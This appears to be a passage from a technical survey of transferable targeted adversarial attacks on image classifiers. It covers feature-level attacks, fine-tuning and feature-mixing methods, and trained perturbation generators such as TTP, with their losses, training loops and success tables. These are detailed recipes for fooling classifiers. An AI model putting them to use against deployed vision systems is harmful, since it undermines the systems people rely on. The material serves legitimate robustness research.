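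Saliency maps show which pixels a classifier's score is most sensitive to. Inkawhich and colleagues made them with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of an image. In DenseNet-121, the maps for early layers covered large areas of the image, while those for the layers that transfer well covered only specific regions that also matter to the output. This fits the idea that the network represents something like a class by that depth. But the maps were made for only a handful of chosen images, with no quantitative measure, and a map of one network cannot show whether another network relies on the same regions.

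The fourth measurement is class separability, the number of extra FDA steps needed to reach another class. VGG19 scored far below the other two surrogates. All the layers separated the classes to some extent, even those close to the input, and DenseNet-121, the best surrogate, generally separated them most. That fits the ranking of the surrogates, but it has little bearing on the shift from task-specific to model-specific features, because a network could separate its classes with features that other networks share or with features of its own.

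### Attacking several layers at once

The 2020 follow-up extends FDA from one layer to several. Each of the $N$ chosen layers gets an auxiliary classifier for the target class. The attack maximises the average of the single-layer objectives and, in its full version, also minimises the ordinary cross-entropy loss $H$ at the surrogate's output:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l \in L} \left[ p(y = y_{tgt} \mid f_l(x+\delta)) + \eta\, \frac{\lVert f_l(x+\delta) - f_l(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert f_l(x) \rVert_2} \right] - \gamma\, H(f(x+\delta), y_{tgt})$$

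Inkawhich and colleagues call this FDA$^{(N)}$+xent, and the version without the last term FDA$^{(N)}$. They set $\gamma$ to 0.0001, so when the surrogate gives the target class a probability of 0.001, the output term is only about 0.0007, while the auxiliary probabilities range from 0 to 1. Like the disruption term, the output term probably matters only once the auxiliary classifiers are confident.

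ResNet-50 has 14 candidate layers in this experiment, which makes 2,002 possible sets of five. Inkawhich and colleagues used a greedy search, which takes 60 trials, instead of testing every set. They attacked 200 held-out images from each layer alone and kept the layer with the highest targeted success. They then added the remaining layer that gave the highest success in combination, and repeated this step up to five layers, where the gains levelled off. For ResNet-50 the search selected the 12th block first, then the 7th, 9th, 13th and 6th.

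The test used the same 75,000 attacks per pair of networks as the earlier test, where the momentum attack reached 3.0% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. The targeted success rates were as follows.

| Layers attacked | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | The same, plus output term | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | The same, plus output term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 40.3% | 20.4% | 37.4% |
| 2 | 28.4% | 51.7% | 22.3% | 40.5% |
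| 3 | 31.0% | 55.2% | 22.2% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 38.1% | 57.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| 5 | 38.6% | 57.9% | 44.4% | 50.1% |

When attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, using five layers doubled the success rate, and using five layers and the output term tripled it. Inkawhich and colleagues chose ResNet-50's layers using this pair, which may have inflated the gains. But the same five layers also roughly tripled success on victim networks that played no part in the search: from 13.6% to 43.5% on VGG16, from 17.1% to 51.6% on ResNet-152 and from 7.1% to 22.9% on MobileNetv2.

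The single-layer results with the smaller classifiers are rather low, however. With the original paper's larger auxiliary classifiers, a single layer had given 24.3% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 and 30.9% from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50. Part of the gain from extra layers therefore makes up for what the smaller classifiers lost. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, three layers with the smaller classifiers did worse than one layer with the larger ones.

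Inkawhich and colleagues also compared adding a layer to FDA with adding a whole surrogate network to an ensemble attack that uses the networks' outputs. FDA performed much better in almost all cases. The ensembles improved most when the added network was related to the victim, such as VGG19 when the victim was VGG16.

### What the output term does to the diagnosis

An attack using one layer plus the output term reached a transfer rate of 40.3%, slightly higher than an attack using five intermediate layers without that term. This conflicts with the usual explanation that the output layer makes targeted transfer fail, and with the original FDA paper's conclusion that perturbations of classification-layer features are "overly model-specific". If information from the output layer hurt transfer, adding it should have lowered the rate.

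The disruption curves suggest why the output term helped. Without it, the auxiliary classifier gave the perturbed features in the middle of the network a target-class probability of nearly 100%, but disruption fell sharply in the last few layers of both surrogate and victim, and the later layers of the same network often did not classify the image as the target class. This can happen because a high classifier score does not guarantee that the features match the class feature distribution. The output term raised disruption in the last layers of both networks, so its effect was not limited to the surrogate's peculiarities.

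The fourth layer that the search added to DenseNet-121 lies halfway through the final block, well past the peak, where the features should already be specific to the model. In the table, adding this layer raised success from 22.2% to 43.7%. The gain was much smaller with the output term in place, so the effects of the late layer and the output term seem to overlap partly.

The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that the output alone is a poor guide in a short attack because the attack can produce the target output without changing the features in the middle of the network. Once auxiliary classifiers constrain the middle layers, the output's information is useful. Including the output lowered success when the victim had learned only 15 broad classes, which suggests that it carries information about boundaries that networks share when they learn the same labels. It also made the attack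 slightly weaker when untargeted. With five layers, the error rate on DenseNet-121 fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

### Fine-tuning a finished image at one layer

Some attacks work on the middle layers of a network without any model of the target class. Feature-space fine-tuning (FFT) takes an image that an ordinary targeted attack has already made, such as a dog altered to be classified as a parachute, and improves it with a few more steps at one intermediate layer. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes FFT and builds a successor on it.

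1. Run an ordinary attack on the surrogate's output for 160 steps.
2. For each value in the feature map at the chosen layer, compute how fast the parachute logit would rise if that value went up. Repeat this on copies of the image with random parts masked out and average the results, so that accidents of a single pass cancel. This gives a weight for each feature, $\bar\Delta^{t}$.
3. Compute weights for "dog" on the clean photograph in the same way, $\bar\Delta^{o}$, and combine the two as $\bar\Delta = \bar\Delta^{t} - 0.2\,\bar\Delta^{o}$.
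4. Take ten more steps that maximise the sum of $\bar\Delta \cdot f_k(x')$ over all the features, where $x'$ is the image and $k$ the layer, without leaving the perturbation budget.

The weights come from the surrogate's own logits, so nothing needs to be trained. For both ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, Zeng and colleagues use the last layer of the third block, which is at or next to the peak in the original FDA experiment.

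The table compares FFT with an older scheme, the intermediate level attack (ILA), and with averaging along fine-tuning (AaF), a successor to FFT from the same researchers. ILA computes no weights and pushes the feature map further in the direction the first attack moved it. AaF follows FFT but returns a weighted average of the images along the fine-tuning path instead of the last one, because the path tends to circle the edge of a good region. The table gives targeted success for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16, on 1,000 images from the 2017 competition. The attacks without fine-tuning ran for 200 steps.

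| Attack | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.9% | 44.9% | 30.5% |
| Cross-entropy + ILA | 9.8% | 61.9% | 41.1% |
| Cross-entropy + FFT | 9.0% | 60.4% | 49.3% |
| Cross-entropy + AaF | 13.6% | 66.3% | 60.2% |
| Logit | 9.1% | 70.0% | 61.9% |
| Logit + ILA | 15.7% | 73.5% | 63.6% |
| Logit + FFT | 15.8% | 75.3% | 64.1% |
| Logit + AaF | 18.7% | 78.6% | 69.3% |

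Every kind of fine-tuning helped, and it helped weak attacks more than strong ones. ILA came close to FFT almost everywhere, although it does not look for the features that matter for the target class. Much of the benefit may therefore come from enlarging a perturbation that already points in roughly the right direction, which would fit the surprising value of the disruption term in FDA+fd. AaF did best, but it also smooths the weights and masks patches where FFT masks single pixels, so the averaging may not explain all of its advantage.

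Without fine-tuning, the logit attack reached 70.0% on DenseNet-121 using only the output layer, above the 57.9% of FDA with five layers and the output term. These figures cannot be used to rank the methods, because they come from different images and the logit attack had 200 steps and randomly resized inputs, while FDA had ten plain steps. The logit attack's result does show that an attack on the output layer can transfer well when it has enough steps and a loss whose gradient does not fade.

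FFT's score depends mostly on the image it starts from. Zeng, Chen and Peng write on their code page, *TA feature FT*, that comparing FFT directly with the logit attack "does not make sense", and that the fair comparison is between an attack with FFT and the same attack without it. Wang and colleagues made the direct comparison in their 2026 benchmark and found FFT slightly behind the logit attack, so their result is not evidence that fine-tuning fails.

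### Disturbing the features during the attack

Clean Feature Mixup, or CFM, leaves the loss at the output and interferes with the features on the way there. Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, attach a small module to every fully connected layer of the surrogate and to the deeper convolutional layers, those whose output is at most a sixteenth of the image's size. In one extra forward pass, each module stores the features of a batch of unperturbed images. The logit attack then runs for 299 steps, one fewer than the usual 300, to make up for the extra pass. At each step every module has a one in ten chance of switching on, and when it does, it blends stored features $f^c$ into the current ones:

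$$f' = (1 - \alpha) \odot f + \alpha \odot f^c$$

The stored features belong to a random image of the batch, which may be the attacked image itself, and the module draws a separate $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.75 for each channel. Suppose the attack has raised a "parachute" channel from 2 to 10. If the module blends in the dog photograph's own clean features with $\alpha = 0.5$, the channel drops to 6, losing half the increase. If it blends in the features of a goose, it acts like a rival attack towards "goose". Byun and colleagues reason that a perturbation which relies on a few features will not survive such interference, so the attack must spread its effect over many. Some of these should matter to the victim too.

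With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CFM raised the average targeted success on nine victims to 72.0%, from 44.0% for the same attack without mixing. With Inception-v3, a much poorer surrogate, the average rose from 4.9% to 32.9%. These averages exclude the surrogate, which Byun and colleagues include in theirs. CFM increased the time per image by only about 13%.

The ablation by Byun and colleagues partly supports the rivalry explanation. On ten hard victim networks, the full method averaged 61.9%. It still reached 55.7% when each image was mixed only with its own clean features, and 59.2% when the modules mixed in features of other images under attack. Admix, which blends other images into the input image, reached 37.0%. Where the mixing happens seems to matter more than what is mixed in. Byun and colleagues left out the shallow layers because low-level features change a lot when the attack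 resizes the image, and mixing there would disturb the attack too much. This is a reason to mix in deeper layers, but it does not identify a particular one.

CFM's success also supports the usual diagnosis less than Wang and colleagues' benchmark suggests. They count CFM among the methods that manipulate intermediate representations, and it is their best example of such a method beating attacks on the logits. But CFM itself maximises a logit, and it alters the intermediate features only to make that harder.

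Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, argue that random obstacles are weaker than they could be. Their method, FTM, adds a small learned disturbance to the features of the deeper layers. The attack changes the image to lower its loss and, at the same time, changes the disturbance to raise it. A single backward pass provides both updates, so FTM needs about as much compute as CFM. The disturbance is 1% of the size of the features it alters, and FTM also keeps the clean-feature mixing. On the same nine victims, the average from ResNet-50 rose from CFM's 72.0% to 75.1%, and to 77.4% when the attack used two separately disturbed copies of the surrogate.

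Too much disturbance and mixing can make the attack fail. When Liang and colleagues applied both at every eligible layer in every step, the surrogate classified only 3.8% of clean images correctly, and the attack almost never succeeded. *RaPA* (2025) instead removes random subsets of the surrogate's weights at each step and updates the image using several of the resulting copies, so that the perturbation cannot depend on the same few weights throughout.

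## Training a network to produce perturbations for one target class

An iterative attack computes a new perturbation for every photograph. A perturbation generator is a neural network that the attacker trains in advance on many images, to push all of them towards one target class such as "parachute". It then needs no gradient steps at the time of the attack. Gu and colleagues divide transfer attacks in this way, into optimisation-based and generation-based methods.

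A generator also differs from a universal perturbation, which is one fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every image. Let $f$ be the surrogate and $L$ a loss that falls as the surrogate's output gets closer to the target class. The three kinds of attack then solve different problems, all within the perturbation budget:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{iterative attack:}\quad & \min_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta)) \ \text{ separately for each image } x \\
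\text{universal perturbation:}\quad & \min_{\delta} \mathbb{E}_x\, L(f(x+\delta)) \\
\text{generator:}\quad & \min_{\theta} \mathbb{E}_x\, L(f(x+\delta_\theta(x)))
\end{aligned}$$

The generator's parameters $\theta$ are the same for all images, but the perturbation $\delta_\theta(x)$ still depends on the image.

In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) used the same kind of network to produce universal and image-dependent perturbations. For the universal version, they fed the network one fixed random pattern and added the output to every photograph. For the image-dependent version, they fed it the photograph itself. With a budget of 10 and Inception-v3 as the network under attack, the universal perturbations reached the target class on 52.0% of ImageNet validation images, averaged over ten target classes, and the image-dependent ones on 89.1%. For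 the class "knot", the rates were 63.6% and 95.0%. These rates were measured on the surrogate itself, so they show the value of adapting to the photograph but do not measure transfer.

Generators are fast once trained. Poursaeed and colleagues report 0.28 milliseconds per image, but 336 milliseconds for street scenes with several times as many pixels. These two figures are hard to reconcile. Zhao and colleagues needed about three seconds per image for a 300-step iterative attack on a different graphics processor.

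### The training loop

Training involves two networks, a generator and a surrogate. The generator usually has a design from style transfer, with layers that shrink the image, process it and enlarge it again. The surrogate is a pretrained classifier that returns class scores and whose parameters stay frozen. Many papers call it the discriminator, although in generative adversarial networks, where the term comes from, the discriminator trains against the generator and learns to tell real images from generated ones. Poursaeed and colleagues also tried adding this real-or-generated loss, but it gave worse results.

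One round of training goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of source images, such as dogs, cars and teapots. A targeted attack does not need their labels.
2. Run them through the generator, which returns images of the same size. Nothing yet limits how far these differ from the originals.
3. Smooth the output with a fixed Gaussian filter, which replaces each value with a weighted average of the 3 by 3 block around it. This removes fine, high-frequency noise.
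4. Clip every value to the budget around the original image, as an iterative attack does.
5. Run the clipped images through the frozen surrogate.
6. Compute the loss from the surrogate's output.
7. Run the gradient back through the surrogate, the clipping and the smoothing to the generator's parameters, and update only those.

With $G_\theta$ for the generator and $W$ for the smoothing filter, steps 2 to 4 are

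$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\big(\min(x+\epsilon,\ \max(W * G_\theta(x),\ x-\epsilon))\big)$$

where the outer clip keeps the values in the legal range for pixels.

Because clipping happens during training, the generator learns from the same images that the surrogate receives. If clipping came only after training, the generator could learn large changes that stop working once they are cut down to 16. But clipping also means that a value already at the edge of the budget passes no gradient back, so the generator learns only from values still inside it.

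The training loop varies a little between papers. Poursaeed and colleagues train the generator to output the perturbation rather than the whole image, and they scale the perturbation instead of clipping it. If the largest value is 40 and the budget is 10, they multiply every value by 0.25, so a value of 8 becomes 2. Clipping would have left the 8 unchanged and used more of the budget. They also don't use a smoothing step.

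### Losses that need only the target label

Poursaeed and colleagues train the generator with the logarithm of the cross-entropy, $\log(-\log p_{y^*})$, where $p_{y^*}$ is the surrogate's probability for the target class. The extra logarithm looks like a detail, but it counters the fading gradient that hampers iterative attacks with cross-entropy. It divides that gradient, $p_{y^*} - 1$, by the cross-entropy itself:

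$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_{y^*}} \log(-\log p_{y^*}) = \frac{p_{y^*} - 1}{-\log p_{y^*}}$$

At a probability of 0.5 this is −0.72, at 0.9 it is −0.95, and it approaches −1 as the probability approaches 1.

The Cross-Domain Attack, from *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), has a different loss for untargeted attacks. The generator maximises a "relativistic" cross-entropy, which applies the softmax to the change in the logits between the clean image and the perturbed one:

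$$\max_\theta\ \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x') - f(x),\ y\big)$$

The benefit of the relativistic loss is easiest to see at the start, when the perturbed image is still the same as the clean one. If the surrogate gives the dog photograph a probability of 0.9997 for "dog", the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the dog logit is only −0.0003, so the generator gets almost no signal. The relativistic loss instead applies softmax to the differences between the two images' logits. These are all zero, so each of the 1,000 classes gets a probability of 0.001 and the gradient is −0.999. With ResNet-152 as surrogate and a generator trained on paintings, the relativistic loss raised the error rate on DenseNet-121 from 66.5% to 75.2%.

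For targeted attacks the published loss is the sum of two cross-entropies:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathrm{CE}(f(x'), y^*) + \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y)$$

The second term depends only on the clean image and the frozen surrogate, so its gradient with respect to the generator's parameters is zero. As printed, the targeted Cross-Domain Attack therefore trains its generator with plain cross-entropy.

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues trained the untargeted version against ResNet-50 and found error rates of 95.9% to 99.2% on three other convolutional networks. On ViT, a transformer that splits the image into patches and relates them to one another, the error rate was 38.3%, still well above the momentum attack's 14.5%.

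### Matching the outputs of real target images

Both of these generators learn the target class only through its label and are trained to maximize that class's score. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) instead used photographs of the target class in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*. Their attack, Transferable Targeted Perturbations (TTP), passes real photographs of the class, such as parachutes, through the frozen surrogate and trains the generator to make perturbed images produce similar outputs. For each target class they used 1,300 photographs from the ImageNet training set, and 50,000 random ImageNet images as sources.

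The loss has three parts. The first compares the surrogate's output for a perturbed image with its output for a target photograph. Softmax turns each output into probabilities, $p$ for the perturbed image and $q$ for the photograph, and the loss adds the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Naseer and colleagues add the two because the divergence is not symmetric. Suppose there are three classes, "dog", "parachute" and "balloon". The perturbed dog gets (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a real parachute gets (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Then

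$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = 0.7 \log\frac{0.7}{0.1} + 0.2 \log\frac{0.2}{0.8} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.1} = 1.08$$

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.7} + 0.8 \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.1} = 0.91$$

and the loss is 2.00, to two decimals.

Unlike cross-entropy, this loss can penalise too much confidence. If the generator pushes the output for the perturbed dog to (0.001, 0.998, 0.001), the cross-entropy for "parachute" is almost zero, but the TTP loss is 0.96, because the surrogate was less certain about the real parachute. The loss reaches zero only when the two outputs agree. It therefore partly distinguishes a typical member of the class from an image that merely scores highly, although the difference is small if the surrogate is nearly certain about most parachute photographs.

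The second direction, $D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, equals the usual cross-entropy loss with the photograph's probabilities in place of the label, minus a constant that the generator cannot change. Each perturbed image is paired at random with the parachute photograph at the same position in the batch. Over many batches, the loss therefore pulls the outputs for all perturbed images towards a kind of average parachute output, and doesn't match the spread of the class's outputs.

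The second part, $\mathcal{L}^{aug}$, is the same loss on a copy of each source image altered by a random rotation, crop, flip, colour change or conversion to greyscale. The generator then perturbs the copy separately, within the budget around the copy, not the original. The target photographs are not altered. This is meant to make the generator add patterns that still work when the image changes, since a victim may process the features differently from the surrogate.

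The third part, $\mathcal{L}^{sim}$, compares how similar images are to one another within a batch. For the perturbed images, Naseer and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between the surrogate's output for image $i$ and its output for the altered copy of image $j$. For the target photographs, they compute it between photographs $i$ and $j$:

$$S^s_{ij} = \cos\big(f(x'_i),\, f(\tilde{x}'_j)\big), \qquad S^t_{ij} = \cos\big(f(t_i),\, f(t_j)\big)$$

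A softmax over each row turns both matrices into probabilities, $\bar S^s$ and $\bar S^t$, and the loss is again the divergence in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}^{sim} = \sum_{i,j} \bar S^t_{ij} \log \frac{\bar S^t_{ij}}{\bar S^s_{ij}} + \sum_{i,j} \bar S^s_{ij} \log \frac{\bar S^s_{ij}}{\bar S^t_{ij}}$$

In a batch of two, the first parachute photograph might have a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.6 with the second, giving the row (1, 0.6). The perturbed dog might have a similarity of 0.9 with its own altered copy and 0.1 with the altered copy of a perturbed car, giving the row (0.9, 0.1). The softmax turns these rows into (0.60, 0.40) and (0.69, 0.31), and the difference between them adds about 0.04 to the loss. The loss falls as the similarity between the perturbed dog and the perturbed car approaches the similarity between the two parachutes.

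The total loss gives the three parts equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}^{aug} + \mathcal{L}^{sim}$$

Training takes 20 passes over the source images, with two perturbed versions of each image per pass. This requires 2 million runs forwards and backwards through the surrogate, about as many as a 300-step iterative attack needs for 6,700 photographs.

Naseer and colleagues describe the loss as matching distributions in the surrogate's "latent space", independently of its class boundaries. This is accurate for a surrogate trained without labels, where the loss uses the features the network outputs. They report that a generator trained this way still beat the two earlier generators trained on labelled surrogates. But when the surrogate is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, that space has 1,000 dimensions, one for each class. TTP then works at the output layer, like the momentum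 attack, but applies a different loss to the output. In this case it is not a feature attack in the sense of FDA, which acts on a middle layer.

### How often the generators reach the target

Naseer and colleagues trained one generator for each of ten target classes, among them "parachute", "goose" and "fire truck". They perturbed every ImageNet validation image outside the target class, 49,950 images per target, with a budget of 16. The table gives the targeted success rate averaged over the ten classes. The VGG19 used here has batch normalisation, which rescales the values between layers. With diverse inputs, the iterative attack randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient calculation. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* proposed the Poincaré and triplet loss as a replacement for cross-entropy.

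| Attack | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG19 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | VGG19 to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack | 3.4% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Diverse inputs | 15.5% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| Poincaré and triplet loss | 19.4% | 12.0% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Generative Adversarial Perturbations | 71.7% | 58.5% | 47.9% | 15.8% |
| Cross-Domain Attack | 73.6% | 64.6% | 54.3% | 16.2% |
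| TTP | 81.6% | 78.2% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| TTP trained on paintings | 84.8% | 73.1% | 71.4% | 42.9% |

The largest gain in transfer comes from using a generator. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the two older generators reached the target more than four times as often as the attack with diverse inputs, and TTP added another eight to ten percentage points. On ResNet-50 itself, the three generators did slightly worse than the momentum attack, succeeding on 96.3% to 97.0% of images compared with 98.8%. Part of the reason may be that a generator must produce perturbations for 50,000 different images with one set of parameters, so it is less able to exploit the peculiarities of a single image.

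The gap between iterative attacks and generators is less certain than it appears in the table. Naseer and colleagues ran the iterative attacks with each attack's default settings, and Zhao and colleagues showed that targeted attacks run for the usual few steps stop long before they converge. The comparison among the three generators avoids this problem because they share the same architecture. It is unclear how much of TTP's lead comes from its loss. In *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), TTP averaged only about 3% above a generator trained with cross-entropy.

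Later tests reproduced the headline figure fairly closely. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, Zhao and colleagues measured 79.6% for TTP and Zeng and colleagues 79.5%.

Naseer and colleagues also compared generators with the feature attacks in a smaller test, with source images only from the other nine target classes. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the Activation Attack reached 2.0%, FDA on one layer 21.0%, FDA on several layers 48.3% and TTP 84.4%. The difference was greatest for VGG19, from which feature attacks had always transferred badly. From VGG19 to ResNet-50, FDA on several layers reached 5.4% and TTP 47.1%. So a poor surrogate for one kind of attack can be usable for another, and VGG19's low class separability cannot be the only reason feature attacks transferred badly from it.

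Success rates vary widely with the target class. TTP succeeded on 95.2% of images from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 when the target was "lipstick" and on 49.6% when it was "rapeseed". Naseer and colleagues repeated the test with 100 targets, one drawn at random from each of 100 groups of classes, to check that the original ten were not unusually easy. Success rates fell to 77.5% for TTP, 58.1% for Generative Adversarial Perturbations and 60.3% for the Cross-Domain Attack, a larger drop for the two older generators than for TTP.

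According to *Everywhere Attack*, TTP needs a separate generator for every pair of surrogate and target class, so covering every ImageNet class from one surrogate would take 1,000 generators. Naseer and colleagues trained generators for 100 classes on ResNet-50 only.

### Training on paintings

The source images need not look like the images that the attacker later perturbs. The Cross-Domain Attack showed this for untargeted attacks, using generators trained on about 80,000 paintings or 50,000 comics. A generator trained on paintings against Inception-v3 made ResNet-152 misclassify 98.9% of ImageNet-style photographs at a budget of 16, compared with 98.1% for the same generator trained on ImageNet photographs.

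The 2019 paper credits the relativistic loss, which is meant to teach the generator a contrast between clean and perturbed images that does not depend on the kind of image. The loss helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because perturbations from a generator trained with ordinary cross-entropy also transferred from paintings to photographs, with the 66.5% error rate on DenseNet-121 given above, and TTP does not use the relativistic loss.

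Naseer and colleagues tested targeted attacks on twelve pairs of networks. The version of TTP trained on photographs did better than the version trained on paintings on ten of them, but never by more than about five points. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the paintings version had a success rate of 84.8%, three points higher than the photographs version.

The generator does nearly as well when its source images are all paintings, which suggests that most of what it learns is about the target class, parachutes. If it had learned mainly how to turn dogs and cars into parachutes, it should have done badly. However, the frozen surrogate was trained on ImageNet, and the 1,300 target photographs also came from there, so the attacker still needs images of the target class that are similar to the victim's training data.

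### What the generator draws before clipping

The generator's output before step 4 shows what it would add to a photograph if the perturbation's size were not limited. Naseer and colleagues trained two TTP generators for "snowmobile", one against DenseNet-121 and one against DenseNet-169, a deeper network of the same family. The unclipped images from the DenseNet-121 generator emphasise the snowmobile's blades, while those from the DenseNet-169 generator emphasise the pine trees in the background. The patterns also change with the photograph, so the generators have not simply learned a universal perturbation. Poursaeed and colleagues had similarly found that their targeted perturbations contained features of both the target class and the input image.

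Zhao and colleagues compared such images with the unbounded perturbations of their iterative logit attack and found that TTP's showed the target class more clearly. They suggest that training on many images teaches the generator the features of the class well, even from a single surrogate.

Clipping then removes most of the picture that the generator produced. It limits each pixel's change to 16 steps, so a dark pixel that the generator would turn white becomes only 16 steps lighter, as does a pixel that it would lighten by 20. The clipped perturbation mostly shows where the image should get lighter or darker, with little information about how much. A person sees the original photograph with a faint texture over it, while the victim network often classifies it as the target.

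The snowmobile images also suggest why a second surrogate might help. A generator trained against DenseNet-169 alone may use much of its perturbation budget on pine trees, which are not part of a snowmobile, even if the victim relies more on the blades. Naseer and colleagues trained generators against four networks of one family at once, so that the perturbation had to work on all of them. With four ResNets as surrogates, the targeted success rate on DenseNet-121 rose from 81.6% to 94.4%.

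## What makes a trained generator's perturbations transfer

Naseer and colleagues say TTP's perturbations transfer because the generator learns to match real photographs of the target class instead of a class label. If so, a generator that never sees a target photograph should do clearly worse, and one that pushes images past the outputs that real photographs produce should gain nothing by it. Later experiments bear on both predictions.

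### What the matching loss compares

When the surrogate is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, TTP compares outputs from the classifier's output layer. These outputs contain information about class boundaries, because a boundary is the set of images for which the two largest class probabilities are equal. TTP also depends on the target label indirectly, since all 1,300 target photographs come from one ImageNet class and someone has to know the class to pick them.

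The random pairing pulls every perturbed image towards an average parachute output, and a little algebra shows which average. Take a perturbed image with output $p$, and average TTP's main loss over the outputs $q$ of all the target photographs:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big] = D_{KL}(p\,\|\,g) + D_{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p) + \text{const}$$

where $\bar q$ is the ordinary average of the photographs' outputs and $g$ is their geometric average, rescaled to add up to 1. The constant does not depend on the generator. Suppose there are only two parachute photographs, and the surrogate's probabilities for "parachute", "balloon" and "dog" are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for one and (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) for the other. Then $\bar q$ is (0.790, 0.155, 0.055) and $g$ is (0.899, 0.064, 0.037), and these two lists are all that the loss passes on about the class.

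The same output $p$ is therefore best for every perturbed image, whatever it shows. The loss on augmented copies has the same form, so only the neighbourhood term could preserve any of the variety among real parachute photographs.

The best reply is that TTP succeeds with MoCo, a surrogate trained without labels, which shows that matching can work without boundary information. But this does not establish that matching explains TTP's results on surrogates trained with labels, which account for almost all of its published success rates. For those surrogates, the most one can say for the photographs is that the surrogate's average output on them contains more information than a label does, for example that parachutes look slightly like balloons.

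### What TTP's ablation separates

Naseer and colleagues added the parts of TTP one at a time, using ResNet-50 as the source network to attack a VGG16 trained on Stylized ImageNet. In that dataset, the photographs are repainted in the styles of various paintings so that texture no longer indicates the class. The matching loss alone more than doubled the targeted success rate of the older generators. Smoothing the generator's output raised the rate, adding augmented copies with their own matching loss raised it markedly, and the neighbourhood term raised it further. The full method did better after one pass over the source images than the older generators did after 20.

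TTP's lead is unusually large on networks trained on stylised images. On a stylised ResNet-50, TTP reached 30.2%, against 13.0% for Generative Adversarial Perturbations and 9.2% for the Cross-Domain Attack. On an ordinary DenseNet-121, its lead was only eight to ten percentage points.

The appendix gives numbers for two of the ingredients, averaged over the ten target classes.

| TTP trained on | VGG16 | VGG16, stylised |
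|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no augmentation | 63.5% | 17.8% |
| ResNet-50, with augmentation | 78.8% | 30.3% |
| Four ResNets, with augmentation | 89.1% | 53.6% |

The gains varied widely between classes. On the ordinary VGG16, augmentation raised "hippopotamus" from 43.9% to 94.9%, which accounts for a third of the average gain, but barely changed "grey owl", from 56.5% to 56.7%. The four surrogates then raised "grey owl" to 85.1%. Naseer and colleagues write that augmentation and multiple surrogates both help every target, but their table has exceptions. On the stylised VGG16, for instance, augmentation lowered "parachute" from 36.2% to 33.2%.

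The proposed explanation for why augmentation helps is that patterns which survive changes to the image also survive another network's processing. This seems plausible, but it doesn't involve the target distribution, so the same augmented copies should help a generator trained with any loss.

### Changing only the loss

A cleaner test changes only the loss used in training. *Logit Margin Matters* did this with ResNet-50 as the frozen surrogate, TTP's ten target classes, a perturbation budget of 16 and the same 49,950 validation images per target. Its generators were trained without photographs chosen from the target class. The published averages are 83.12% for TTP, 80.20% for plain cross-entropy and 91.98% for cross-entropy with the logits divided by 5.

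Those averages include the attack on ResNet-50 itself, which the table omits and where every method is close to 100%. The second cross-entropy row comes from *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022), in which Zhao, Chu and colleagues trained a generator against one fixed ResNet-50 as a baseline for their own method. WideResNet-50-2 is a ResNet-50 with wider layers.

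| Generator's loss | VGG19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | WideResNet-50-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Adversarial Perturbations | 58.5% | 71.7% | 64.9% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| TTP | 78.2% | 81.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 79.7% |
| Cross-entropy (*Logit Margin Matters*) | 70.4% | 79.0% | 76.2% | 78.2% | 76.0% |
| Cross-entropy (Zhao, Chu and colleagues) | 71.3% | 81.7% | 78.4% | 78.9% | 77.6% |
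| Cross-entropy, logits divided by 5 | 86.7% | 90.6% | 90.3% | 93.2% | 90.2% |
| Angle loss | 93.1% | 93.6% | 93.2% | 94.4% | 93.6% |

Plain cross-entropy comes within two to four points of TTP, and most of the remaining gap is on VGG19. A generator therefore loses little without target photographs, so the matching account's first prediction largely fails. The older generator's much lower figures must be at least partly due to other details of its training, perhaps the missing smoothing step.

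### Why plain cross-entropy stalls

The rows for rescaled logits and the angle loss do much better than TTP. *Logit Margin Matters* explains this by the fading gradient of cross-entropy. Let $\phi$ be the features that enter the surrogate's last layer, and $W_i$ the weights with which that layer computes the logit of class $i$. For target class $t$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = -\sum_i p_i\,(W_t - W_i)$$

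Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss moves the features towards the target class's weights and away from those of each other class, in proportion to that class's current probability.

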